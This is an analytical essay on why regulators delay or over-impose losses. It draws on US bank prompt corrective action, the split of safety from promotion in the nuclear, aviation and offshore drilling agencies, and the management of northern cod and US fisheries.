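Governments are also slower to act when many banks are in trouble. In *Too Many to Fail?*, Brown and Dinç used the same banks to compare countries where the other banks were fairly weak with countries where they were fairly healthy. Governments took over or closed banks at a rate about 15 to 40% higher where the other banks were healthier, and those with large budget deficits were especially reluctant to act in a weak system. Lack of money is part of the reason, but officials can also blame a recession more easily when twenty banks fail than when one does.

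### Prompt corrective action

Congress responded to the thrift crisis in 1991 by taking some of the choice away from regulators. The section of the law called *Prompt corrective action* tells them to deal with troubled banks "at the least possible long-term loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund". Regulators must place every insured bank in one of five categories according to its capital, and take harsher steps as it falls. These were the main thresholds in 2011:

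| Category | Total capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Core capital as a share of total assets | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | No restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits bought through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | The bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
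| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Tighter restrictions, which can include replacing managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | Not used | Tangible equity of 2% or less | Regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days |

Risk-weighted assets count safe holdings, such as government bonds, at less than full value. A bank that fails any one of the tests falls into a category below adequately capitalised.

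In the blame model, a rule like this lowers b, because an official who closes a bank can say the law required it. In the earlier example, the official would act as soon as b fell below 0.5. The rule also raises a, because anyone can check whether an official missed the deadline. Regulators told GAO that the rule had helped state officials close banks despite heavy pressure to wait. They also thought it encouraged banks to hold extra capital, and that the 90 days' notice brought higher bids from buyers.

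The results after 2007 were disappointing. Between the start of 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell below the thresholds and 270 of them failed. All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money, with a median loss of 27.7% of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without triggering the rule, and their median loss was 29.1%. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that the rule reduced losses by one to three percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

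The journal article *Fixing prompt corrective action* reports that average loss rates were higher under the rule than before it. That comparison is hard to interpret because an unusually severe crash happened while the rule was in force.

GAO's main explanation was that capital is a late sign of trouble. A bank's unpaid loans can grow for months before it records the losses that reduce its capital. At the end of 2006, the share of bad loans at banks that later failed was already nearly twice that at healthy banks, and by early 2008 it was more than three times as high. Nearly half of the banks that failed under the rule did so within two quarters of becoming undercapitalised.

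Supervisors had often seen the problems coming. More than four-fifths of the failed banks that GAO checked had been on a watch list, for a median of 631 days before failure. The law allowed but did not require supervisors to act in the months before the trigger, and forbearance had moved to that period. In many cases they took no enforcement action or left it until the final days.

In 2011 GAO recommended triggers based on other measures, such as bad loans or a shortage of cash. It later reviewed credit unions, which are banks owned by their customers, and found some support for acting sooner. The survivors were more likely to have faced early corrective action, though they may also have been healthier to begin with. Bank regulators considered the new triggers but did not add them, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2023).

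Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023 after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Both had strong capital measures in 2022, so the capital rule had not forced anyone to act. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) reported that supervisors had identified many concerns at the two banks as early as 2018 but had issued no enforcement actions. The Federal Reserve began one against Silicon Valley Bank in August 2022 but had not finished it when the bank collapsed seven months later. The FDIC did not substantially downgrade Signature until the day before it failed. The legal news service JD Supra reported that the FDIC blamed a shortage of examiners in New York. The FDIC expected the two failures to cost its deposit insurance fund $22.5 billion.

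By November 2024 GAO had asked Congress to consider requiring the extra triggers. It had also advised the Federal Reserve to set clearer rules for moving from a warning to an order. The Federal Reserve had agreed but had not yet done so. The same weakness can affect any binding limit that depends on a slow measure, such as a catch limit based on an old survey of fish stocks.

### Acting when there was no need

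An earlier trigger would also catch more banks that were never going to fail. If a country had 8,000 banks and 300 were going to fail within two years, a trigger that caught 80% of the failing banks and only 5% of the sound ones would flag 240 failing banks and 385 sound ones. Closing all 625 would be absurd, but asking each of them to raise more capital might be sensible.

GAO recognised this trade-off and warned that healthy banks might take costly and unnecessary steps to avoid a trigger. Critics of the existing rule told GAO that it deters investors who might have rescued a weak bank, and that it makes recessions worse by stopping banks from using their capital when they most need it. Of the 569 banks that fell below the thresholds, 30 were open and out of trouble by September 2010, and a law that closed every bank at the first threshold would have closed them too.

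The best-known case against over-caution concerns medicines. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in several countries, Congress required companies to prove to the FDA that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that this requirement harmed patients more than it helped them. Far fewer new drugs reached the market after 1962. Peltzman reasoned that if the law had mainly kept out useless drugs, then before 1962 sales of many new drugs should have fallen once doctors had tried them. He found little sign of this, and concluded that the law was keeping out good drugs along with the bad.

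One reply is that doctors often can't tell whether a drug works, since many patients get better anyway. Doctors had prescribed some of the ineffective drugs that the FDA removed in the 1970s for years. If doctors learn that slowly, sales figures are a poor guide to what the law prevented. Another reply is that fewer new drugs were appearing in other countries as well. In a 1978 study, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain and found that drug research had become less productive in both, but that the decline was larger in the United States. Regulation therefore probably explains some of the decline, and Peltzman was right that delay harms patients, though how many is much less certain.

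The blame model also explains this error. The victims of a harmful drug are easier to identify than the victims of delay, so a is often larger than b for new products, and regulators tend to be too strict. Once a product is on sale, b rises because its users, employees and shareholders will notice if it disappears. The same agency can therefore be too slow both to approve drugs and to withdraw them.

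Making officials more willing to impose losses would help with the second problem but could make the first one worse, and it wouldn't improve their judgement. A high number of closures doesn't show whether an agency is brave or careless.

Banking regulators at least get some evidence afterwards of whether they closed a bank in time. If they close it while it still has a little capital, the insurance fund should lose little or nothing. A median loss of 27.7% of assets therefore suggests that they closed most of those 270 banks too late, even allowing for the low prices that a failed bank's loans fetch in a crisis. The FDA gets no such figure when it turns down a drug that would have worked.

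## Separating safety from promotion

The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which kept many insolvent thrifts open in the 1980s, was responsible for both supervising thrifts and helping them lend to home buyers. Congress can write a promotional mandate like this into an agency's founding law. A government can create much the same pressure by putting its safety inspectors inside a ministry whose main business is to expand the industry.

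After a disaster, reformers often propose giving safety and promotion to separate agencies, but it is much less clear that this works. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015) reports that splitting the regulator was the consensus recommendation after both the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill and the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster.

### How promotion crowds out safety

Suppose an office of engineers issues drilling permits and also checks the design of wells. If the engineers do minimal checking, they issue 200 permits a year. If they spend half their time on extra checks, they issue 100, and the chance of a blowout that year falls from 2% to 1%. The minister notices the lost permits and revenue every January. Hardly anyone notices the extra safety, since in 98 years out of 100 there would have been no blowout anyway. A director who wants a bigger budget will favour issuing permits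 over extra checks, even without pressure from oil companies.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out a general version of this argument in 1991. People with several tasks focus on those whose results others can measure, especially if their pay depends on those results. Carrigan and Poole give two examples from regulators. The US agency for workplace safety has traditionally spent more time on accidents than on long-term health risks, because accidents are easier to identify. Before the 2008 financial crisis, Britain's Financial Services Authority concentrated on how banks treated their customers, which the press and politicians cared about, and neglected the risks the banks were taking.

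However, both of those agencies were choosing between two kinds of regulation, and promotion had little to do with the choice. Without a promotional mandate, an agency has one less goal that competes with safety work, but its officials may still neglect the safety work that is hardest to measure.

In the blame model, a promotional mandate raises b, the share of the industry's loss for which people hold the official responsible, because an official who stops a project has failed at part of the job. Removing the mandate lowers b, which should make the official quicker to act. But if b falls well below a, the official will stop projects that should go ahead. Critics say this happened in American nuclear regulation.

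### Independence and funding are different protections

An agency can have a single safety mandate, political independence or independent funding without having the other two, though reformers often ask for all three together. Political independence limits what elected politicians can do to an agency's leaders, usually through fixed terms, boards with members from more than one party, and restrictions on dismissal. Independent funding frees the agency from an annual vote on its budget. The Bank Board was formally independent and funded by the thrift industry, but it had a promotional mandate. Safety has been the FAA's legal priority since 1996, but the agency is part of the Department of Transportation and depends on Congress for its budget.

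A change of leadership can affect enforcement even when an agency's mandate stays the same, so a single mandate would be little protection against a pro-industry appointment. Carrigan and Poole describe how President Reagan appointed a pro-industry general counsel in 1981 to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against discrimination at work. The agency's lawsuits fell almost immediately, and rose just as abruptly when the appointee left.

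Industry funding can also give a regulator a reason to slow the industry down. The US offshore drilling regulator kept some of the rent from leases that were not yet producing oil, so according to Carrigan and Poole, it would have gained money by delaying production, although critics blamed those payments for making it lenient.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both encourage civilian nuclear power and decide whether each reactor was safe. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety in January 1975, and a separate agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research and promotion.

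The NRC soon showed that it could impose a large loss. In March 1979 it ordered five reactors to shut because engineers had used a faulty method to calculate whether the reactors' pipes would survive an earthquake. About two weeks later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that the NRC had been preoccupied with licensing and that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced its work. Many of the NRC's staff had come from the Atomic Energy Commission, which may help explain why that outlook persisted.

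After Three Mile Island, the NRC demanded expensive changes at reactors across the country. The split may have made this easier, but the accident would have put heavy pressure on any regulator, and nobody can know how the old commission would have responded.

### The FAA after ValuJet

In February 1996 an internal FAA report suggested that the agency consider re-examining whether ValuJet, a fast-growing cheap airline, was fit to fly. The FAA let ValuJet keep flying. On 11 May a ValuJet jet caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. In June, after intensive inspections, the airline agreed to stop flying, and it stayed grounded for more than three months.

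Congress changed the FAA's mandate that October. It made safety and security the highest priorities and deleted the word "promoting" from the agency's duties, but kept the duty to encourage and develop civil aviation. The members of Congress who negotiated the final text wrote that they wanted to address any public perception of a conflict between promotion and safety, and did not mean to change the FAA's organisation or functions.

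This is a poor test of separation, because so little changed. The FAA imposed a severe loss on ValuJet under its old mandate and later certified the 737 MAX under the new one. Deaths in American airline crashes fell steeply in the decade after 1996, but in the late 1990s airlines, manufacturers and the FAA also began a joint programme to find and remove the common causes of crashes. That programme seems a likelier explanation for the fall in deaths than the removal of one word from the FAA's mandate.

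### The offshore drilling regulator

The Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated drilling safety. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and released about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (The Denver Post, 2010) reported that a consultant had warned six years earlier that the device for stopping blowouts might fail in deep water, and that the agency had required no changes. Inspectors general had also found that employees had accepted gifts from the companies they regulated.

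*Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) recounts that a month after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced he would break up the agency because its missions conflicted. By October 2011, revenue, leasing and safety each had a separate office. Salazar also suspended deepwater drilling for several months in 2010, before the new safety bureau existed. The largest loss the government imposed on the industry in this period therefore came from a politician under public pressure, not from the reorganisation.

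A long quiet period after the split would be weak evidence that it worked. If a blowout of this size had a 1-in-40 chance of happening each year, there would be about a two-in-three chance of getting through the next 16 years without one, even if the new bureaus changed nothing.

### Carrigan's objection

The political scientist Christopher Carrigan has made the most detailed case against blaming disasters on conflicting missions. Carrigan (2017), in *Structured to Fail?*, challenges that explanation for the Gulf spill, the 2008 financial crisis and Fukushima. His evidence on the offshore regulator, which Carrigan and Poole summarise, comes down to three points:

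- Revenue and offshore operations already ran apart. Their staff reported to different associate directors, and only a few senior officials dealt with both.
- Before the spill, every proposed reform of the agency aimed to make the two sides work more closely together, because their separation had hurt revenue collection.
- The government had created the agency to repair an earlier split. Until the 1980s two bureaus had shared the work, and their failure to coordinate cost the government hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

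*Why Agencies Fail*, a post on a Middlebury College blog, offers another explanation for the agency's leniency. It argues that the agency was doing what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected when it sped up permits. If so, those members could put the same pressure on a separate safety bureau.

Carrigan's first point counts strongly against the claim that tax collection corrupted safety oversight, but less strongly against the claim that leasing did, because the same half of the agency leased the seabed and oversaw drilling on it. The 2011 reorganisation separated leasing from safety oversight as well.

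The best reply comes from Carrigan's own research, which compared US agencies using the scores that White House budget examiners gave to government programmes between 2002 and 2008. Regulators that also ran other kinds of programme did worse at meeting their goals than both agencies that mainly regulated, such as the NRC, and agencies that did not regulate at all. In staff surveys, their employees were also less sure how their work related to the agency's goals.

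This supports separation in general, but the scores measured whether programmes met their stated goals, and a regulator could meet those goals without being willing to shut anything down. Many of the other programmes also had nothing to do with promotion. Governments may give mixed missions to agencies whose work is already harder, which would itself lower their scores. Carrigan's two findings are compatible, because mixed missions may reduce agencies' performance on average without having caused this disaster.

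In July 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum partly reversed the offshore split by signing an order that joined the leasing and safety bureaus in a new Marine Minerals Administration (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The Department of the Interior (2026) said the merger would improve coordination and reduce duplication while keeping every existing protection, which is close to Carrigan's argument. Former investigators of the 2010 disaster warned that it could weaken oversight. Both bureaus had already lost scores of staff (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*), so if safety gets worse, it will be hard to tell whether the merger or the staff shortage was the cause.

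Weeks after the merger, the department proposed easing safety rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic. This was the Trump administration's second attempt, according to *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements* (Anchondo, 2026). The administration made its first attempt while the two bureaus were still separate, so the merger does not by itself explain the proposal.

### Japan after Fukushima

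Until 2012 Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant to melt down. A parliamentary inquiry blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner. In September 2012 a new Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced the agency. The government attached it to the environment ministry and gave its five commissioners fixed terms, so Japan changed the regulator's mandate and its degree of independence at the same time.

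All of Japan's reactors had stopped by May 2012, four months before the new authority opened. Owners had shut most of them for routine inspections after the disaster, and national and local politicians withheld consent to restart. Two reactors ran for about a year from that summer, and then Japan had no nuclear power from September 2013 to August 2015. The authority did not shut the reactors, but it wrote much stricter standards in 2013 and made each owner meet them. Of the 54 reactors Japan had before the disaster, 14 had restarted by the end of 2024, including Onagawa 2, which had been shut for more than 13 years.

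Japan had to import gas, oil and coal to replace the lost electricity. The industry ministry estimated that the extra fuel cost about ¥3.6 trillion, or roughly $36 billion, in the 2013 financial year alone. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in 2019 that higher electricity prices led people to heat their homes less, and that this caused at least 1,280 extra deaths in Japan's largest cities between 2011 and 2014, which they judged to be more than the accident itself caused.

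If they are right, much of the shutdown was a wrongful loss, at least for the reactors that later passed their safety reviews with modest changes. Yet those reviews also required owners to build higher sea walls and add backup power, and nobody knows whether these will prevent another Fukushima. Separating safety from promotion explains only part of the loss, since politicians, courts and local opposition also kept reactors shut.

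The clearest evidence that the new authority will impose a loss came in November 2024, when it refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart, its first refusal under the new standards. Japan does not allow important reactor buildings to stand on a fault that may be active. Geologists had found a suspect fault nearby, and the owner, Japan Atomic Power, could not rule out that it was active and ran beneath the reactor. The company had also weakened its case by rewriting geological data in its application.

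Nobody proved that the ground under Tsuruga 2 would move, so the refusal may have deprived the owner of a safe reactor. The owner had to prove that the ground would not move, and the authority decided that it had failed to do so. Refusing the restart probably took less courage than closing a working plant, because the reactor had produced no electricity since 2011 and its workers and customers had already adjusted. The owner may apply again.

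### The case that the NRC was too cautious

In the United States, critics of the NRC argue that separation worked too well. President Trump made their case in a May 2025 executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. He wrote that the country authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, and that only two of the reactors the NRC has authorised since have entered commercial operation. He blamed the agency for protecting people from the most remote risks without considering the downsides of this caution, including pollution from other sources of power.

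Much of the dispute concerns small doses of radiation. The NRC has assumed that harm rises in a straight line with the dose and that no dose is safe. If 1,000 units of radiation raise a person's risk of fatal cancer by 5 percentage points, then on this assumption one unit raises it by 0.005 points, and giving one unit to each of a million people would cause 50 deaths. Nobody could detect 50 extra deaths among the many thousands from other cancers, so critics say the NRC has made companies spend money to prevent deaths that may never happen. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the evidence in 2006 and found it consistent with the straight line, so the claim in Trump's order that the assumption has no sound scientific basis is too strong.

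The reactor counts are weaker evidence against the NRC than they seem. Utilities cancelled dozens of orders in the 1970s and 1980s as demand for electricity slowed and interest rates rose. In 2012 the NRC licensed two reactors in South Carolina that their owners abandoned five years later after costs rose sharply. Still, a long and unpredictable review makes a project more expensive and discourages companies from applying. An agency also has little reason to speed up its reviews if it gets all the blame for a bad reactor and no credit for a new one.

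### Bringing promotion back without a merger

A government can reverse much of a separation without merging any agencies. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act with support from both parties. It told the NRC to add to its mission statement that its regulation would not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The agency's lawyers offered four ways to revise the statement, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025). The Breakthrough Institute, in *Considering Nuclear Energy's Benefit to Society*, objected that the NRC was still denying that it had authority to weigh those benefits in its decisions.

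*US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement*, from World Nuclear News, quotes the NRC's old mission statement, which referred to "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety. The new statement describes the NRC as protecting the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. An efficient safety regulator could accept a duty to avoid unnecessary limits without much difficulty, but a duty to help an industry grow is stronger.

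Trump's order went further, stating that the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety" and directing the agency to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. It also gave the agency 18 months to decide on any new reactor and one year to decide on extending an existing reactor's operation. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and the order called for caps on those fees to enforce the deadlines, so that if the agency took longer, it could not charge for the extra work.

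Supporters can fairly reply that a deadline forces the NRC to decide, not to approve. But it creates the same imbalance that separating safety from promotion was supposed to remove, because anyone can see a missed deadline, while a superficial review may go unnoticed for decades.

The president's control over the agency has grown as well. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the five commissioners, and Hanson said the president had given no cause. The new mission and the risk of dismissal now each give commissioners a reason to keep quiet when they think a reactor design needs another year of study.

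The NRC has changed quickly since then. It began its largest reorganisation since 1987, and in March 2026 it adopted a new licensing framework for reactors. Nuclear Engineering International reported that officials expect reviews under the framework to take 18 months or less and perhaps cost applicants half as much. After a year under the order, the NRC (2026) credited the order with several licensing firsts and said the agency had become faster without sacrificing safety.

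In July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping a rule, about 50 years old, that requires plants to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". The legal limit for a nuclear worker is 50 millisieverts a year. If workers at a plant receive 5 millisieverts, and shielding would cut that to 3 at a modest cost, the current rule generally requires the shielding. Under the proposal, the strictest measures would apply as doses approached the limit, so the plant might be able to leave the shielding out.

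The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the agency was only removing ambiguity and that the dose limits would stay the same (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power*). He expected little change at existing large reactors, but said companies designing smaller ones could move faster. By late August, the NRC was preparing to abandon the rule (Brumfiel, 2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*).

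Enforcement had not collapsed. The law firm Morgan Lewis counted 71 escalated enforcement actions, the more serious kind, in 2025, down from 73 in 2024 but slightly above the five-year average. But many of the 2025 cases probably began before the order, and the count doesn't measure whether inspectors have started to overlook violations. It also excludes conduct that a new rule permits.

Japan has also moved some power back to its industry ministry, which promotes nuclear power, without merging agencies. In 2023 its parliament transferred the rule on how long reactors may operate from the law that the nuclear authority enforces to one that the ministry administers, so the ministry now decides whether reactors may run for longer. Parliament also let owners exclude years spent shut down from the 60-year limit. The authority's commissioners accepted the change by four votes to one, and the authority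 must still approve the safety of ageing reactors.

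## Fishing quotas and limits that decision-makers cannot exceed

Making a separate agency responsible for safety changes who decides, but the new officials can usually still yield to pressure. A binding limit removes some of their discretion. Comparing fisheries helps show how much difference this makes, because governments manage them in very different ways. In Canada, a minister decides how much cod the fleet may catch. In the United States, a committee of scientists sets a ceiling that fishery managers may not exceed. In the north-east Atlantic, several governments share the mackerel stock, and none can impose a limit on the others.

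### Northern cod before the closure

People have fished for northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador since about 1481, according to *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (Harris, 1990), a report to Canada's fisheries minister. European factory trawlers arrived in the 1960s. The catch peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968 and had fallen to 138,500 tonnes by 1978. In 1977 Canada took control of fishing within 200 miles of its coast, an area that held most of the stock. From then on the minister could set the total allowable catch, the most that all boats together may land in a year.

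Government scientists aimed for a catch of about 18% of the fishable cod each year, but their advice did not bind the minister. Their estimates of the stock were also too high. In 1986 George Winters, a scientist in the Department of Fisheries and Oceans, argued in an internal paper that the department had overestimated the stock since 1977, largely because it relied too much on the catch rates of offshore trawlers. Because cod gather in shoals, those rates can stay high while the stock shrinks.

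Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich (1997) report in *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?* that the department's scientific committee then agreed that its earlier estimates had been too high and that boats had been taking cod about twice as fast as intended. In the same document, the committee repeated its view that the stock had grown. That autumn's survey found so many cod that the worry faded, although no cod stock could have grown so much in one year.

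Early in 1989 the scientists lowered their estimate. According to a Government of Canada background paper, the minister would have had to halve the previous year's quota of 266,000 tonnes to meet their target. Instead, the quota was 235,000 tonnes in 1989, 199,262 in 1990 and 190,000 in 1991. *Will northern cod's past also be its future* (2019), by the conservation group Oceans North, recalls widespread warnings at the time that even these smaller cuts would do too much social and economic damage.

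This looks like forbearance, and the blame model from the banking cases fits it well. Halving the quota would have closed fish plants in particular towns within months. The collapse was only a forecast, from scientists who had recently said the stock was growing.

But the scientists were also partly responsible. For 1991, their committee offered options of 100,000, 150,000 and 170,000 tonnes. The lowest met the target, but the committee advised that meeting it that year was unnecessary. An advisory group of industry representatives and government officials then dropped the lowest option and added one of 200,000 tonnes. The minister chose 190,000, more than any of the scientists' options. A rule binding the minister to the scientists' advice would still have allowed 170,000 tonnes, so it would probably not have saved the cod by itself.

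The government closed the fishery in July 1992, putting about 30,000 people out of work. By then the spawning stock, the adult fish able to breed, had shrunk almost a hundredfold.

### Whether officials filtered the science

Hutchings and colleagues blamed the structure of Canada's fisheries department. Until the 1970s, an independent board had done most of the country's fisheries research. After the department took over this work, its scientists had to agree on a single view of each stock, and the reports that reached managers often left out how uncertain that view was.

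Their most striking example is the forecast that accompanied the closure. The department expected the closure to last two years, and the government planned its aid to fishery workers on that basis. A graph in the press release showed the spawning stock growing more than sixfold by 1994, to as much as 600,000 tonnes. That required growth of 126 to 200% a year, while published research on northern cod suggested 9 to 19%. At the published rates, a sixfold increase would take about 10 to 20 years. In 2026, 34 years after the closure, the department put the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes.

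Two more of their examples date from 1995. A draft public report on cod in the nearby Gulf of St Lawrence stated that seals and environmental conditions were unlikely to explain why so many fish had died. A senior official in Ottawa asked whether there was evidence for this, and regional staff deleted the sentence against scientists' advice. The department also reprimanded a scientist who had told a newspaper that the cause of the collapse was "simply overfishing".

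In its memo, the department explained the reprimand by saying that the comments were unbalanced and inconsistent with its published report on the stocks, and that it expected scientists to leave such questions to its chosen spokespeople. Asking for evidence before publishing a claim is also reasonable in itself. Both incidents came three years after the closure, so they cannot have contributed to the collapse, but they suggest that scientists took a risk by disagreeing with the department in public.

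Jake Rice, the department's chief scientist for nearly three decades, told the University of Washington website Sustainable Fisheries UW that by 1990 the scientists were surer of the decline but could not explain it. They considered foreign fleets, seals, and fish that crews had thrown back or not reported. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Fisheries and Oceans later called overfishing the major cause but not the only one, and noted that past reports had found mistakes by fishermen, processors, scientists, managers and politicians.

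Any judgment of the ministers depends partly on how many cod died from causes other than fishing. The department's current model estimates that these deaths peaked around 1992 to 1994, at a rate that would kill about 92% of adult cod in a year. The sea was unusually cold, and capelin, the small fish that cod eat, had collapsed. If the estimate is right, halving the quota in 1989 would have left more cod in the water but might not have prevented the closure. Unreported catches could account for some of the deaths attributed to other causes, although the model is designed to allow for them.

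### A healthy stock by a new standard

Canada reopened the commercial fishery in 2024 with a quota of 18,000 tonnes and raised it to 38,000 in 2025. In June 2026 the fisheries minister, Joanne Thompson, raised it again, to 59,000 tonnes. The Government of Canada's announcement, *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026), described the stock as in the "healthy zone" for the first time since the closure.

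Canada sorts fish stocks into critical, cautious and healthy zones. Until 2023, northern cod was in the critical zone if it had less than about 790,000 tonnes of spawning fish, a line based on the stock's size in the 1980s. The federal fisheries department then moved the line to about 260,000 tonnes, according to Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod Fishery Recovery*. In September 2025 it also changed the line above which the stock counts as healthy.

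The critical zone now ends at 40% of the estimated stock that would support the largest sustainable catch, and the healthy zone starts at 80%. Based on the figures in Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), those lines are at roughly 238,000 and 476,000 tonnes. The cod stock is estimated at 542,000 tonnes, which is healthy by the new standard, with a probability of 70%, but would be critical by the old one.

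Oceans North's *New DFO definitions don't mean northern cod population is healthy* (2025) accused Fisheries and Oceans Canada (DFO) of "lowering the goal posts" for a stock that had hardly grown since 2017. DFO partly concedes the point in its assessment, acknowledging that the stock's apparent status has tended to improve with each assessment by more than the change in the amount of fish would justify.

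Rice defended the revision, arguing that changes in the ocean had made the old target unattainable and that the department had been slow to admit it. If he is right, the old target could have caused a wrongful loss by keeping the fishery closed for good, because the recovery it required was never going to come. Carey Bonnell, a fishing company executive, made a similar argument and added that annual assessments allow the government to change course quickly.

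Some revisions have gone against the industry. The 2026 assessment left out recent results from tagged fish, which conflicted with the other evidence. It put the stock at the start of 2025 at 449,000 tonnes, whereas the department had estimated 524,000 a year earlier.

The new method is risky because a depleted stock can lower its own benchmark. If cod grow slowly and die young, the calculated ideal stock shrinks, and the same number of fish looks healthier. The assessment reports that food and sea temperatures have improved since about 2020. If that continues, the lines should eventually move up again, and the method will be easier to trust if the department then raises them.

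The assessment also estimated the risks of different catches, counting fish taken by all boats and by people fishing for their own use:

| Fish removed each year | Chance that the stock is smaller in 2029 | Chance that it is healthy in 2029 | Chance that it is critical in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 79% | 1% |
| 42,867 tonnes | 36% | 68% | 3% |
| 64,301 tonnes | 44% | 60% | 5% |
| 85,734 tonnes | 53% | 53% | 8% |

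Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* estimated that the 2026 decision would bring total removals to more than 65,000 tonnes, close to the figure in the third row. By these figures, the minister accepted a moderate risk of decline and a small risk of a return to the critical zone. The quota is far below those of the 1980s. But the last two columns depend on the new lines, and under Canadian law the minister could have chosen the fourth row.

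### The American ceiling

The United States manages most of its ocean fishing through eight regional councils. Their voting members include state and federal officials, but people from commercial and recreational fishing hold many of the seats. Before 2006, a council could allow a higher catch than its scientists advised, much as Canadian ministers did.

In 2006 Congress amended the main fisheries law, the Magnuson-Stevens Act, to require an annual catch limit for nearly every managed stock. The requirement took effect in 2010 for stocks that boats were catching too fast, and in 2011 for most others. A fishery council may not set the limit above the level its scientific and statistical committee recommends.

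*Setting an Annual Catch Limit*, from NOAA Fisheries, the federal agency that oversees the councils, describes four steps. Suppose a stock weighs 1,000 tonnes and taking 20% of it a year produces the largest sustainable catch.

1. The council calculates the overfishing limit, which is 20% of 1,000 tonnes, or 200 tonnes.
2. The scientific committee recommends an acceptable biological catch below that, because the stock may be smaller than it looks. Here it recommends 160 tonnes.
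3. The council sets the annual catch limit. It may choose 160 tonnes or less, and councils often choose the full amount.
4. The council may also set a lower target, say 150 tonnes, in case boats report their catches late or wrongly.

If boats land 170 tonnes anyway, the council has to respond, for example by shortening the next season.

The gap between 200 and 160 tonnes is partly a political choice. The council decides how much risk of overfishing it will accept, and the committee works out the catch that matches that risk. If the committee thinks there is a 30% chance that the true overfishing limit is below 160 tonnes, a council that accepts a 30% risk would get a ceiling of 160 tonnes. A council that accepts a 45% risk might get 190. Federal guidelines do not allow a risk above 50%.

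The ceiling gives council members some protection from blame. A member who runs a boat can tell other crews that the law left no choice, and bank supervisors can say the same about their capital rule. The ceiling also moves the argument to the scientific committee, where a lobbyist has to dispute the evidence about the fish and cannot just point to the jobs at stake.

The researcher Scott Crosson analysed this transfer of power in 2013 and noted that the councils still appoint the scientists, an obvious weakness. The law requires committee members to have strong scientific credentials, so a council cannot fill the committee with boat owners, but it could still prefer scientists who tend to judge stocks healthy. This would be harder to do quickly than voting for a higher quota, and other scientists would probably notice.

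How well the ceiling works also depends on the quality of the advice. If an American committee had made the same mistake as the Canadian scientists of the mid-1980s, its council could have followed the law and still overfished the stock.

### What happened to American fish stocks

NOAA keeps one list of stocks subject to overfishing, which boats are catching too fast, and another of overfished stocks, which have too few fish left. A stock can be overfished but not subject to overfishing if managers have cut the catch and the fish have not yet recovered.

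In its report for 2007, the last full year before councils began to adapt to the new law, NOAA listed 41 stocks as subject to overfishing. New Hampshire Public Radio's *U.S. Says Number of Overfished Fish Stocks at All-Time Low* (2018) and NOAA Fisheries' *Status of Stocks 2024* give later counts:

| End of year | Subject to overfishing | Overfished |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 41 of 244 stocks (17%) | 45 of 190 stocks (24%) |
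| 2017 | 30 of 317 stocks (9%) | 35 of 235 stocks (15%) |
| 2024 | 23 of 372 stocks (6%) | 42 of 263 stocks (16%) |

The first list shrank by almost half, even though NOAA could judge many more stocks. The ceiling should affect this result most directly. In 2024, catches stayed within the limits for about 91% of stocks, so boats mostly obeyed them.

The second list, however, grew by seven stocks after 2017. By 2025, 52 stocks had recovered fully since 2000 and 42 were still overfished, according to *Drifting Off Course* (2026), by the American conservation group Ocean Conservancy. The paper also cites a NOAA analysis in which 65% of the stocks in rebuilding plans were flat or shrinking. Some of these were still subject to overfishing, which the law requires managers to end immediately. Warmer water, disease or damaged habitat may be keeping others from recovering, and lower quotas can only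 partly make up for those problems.

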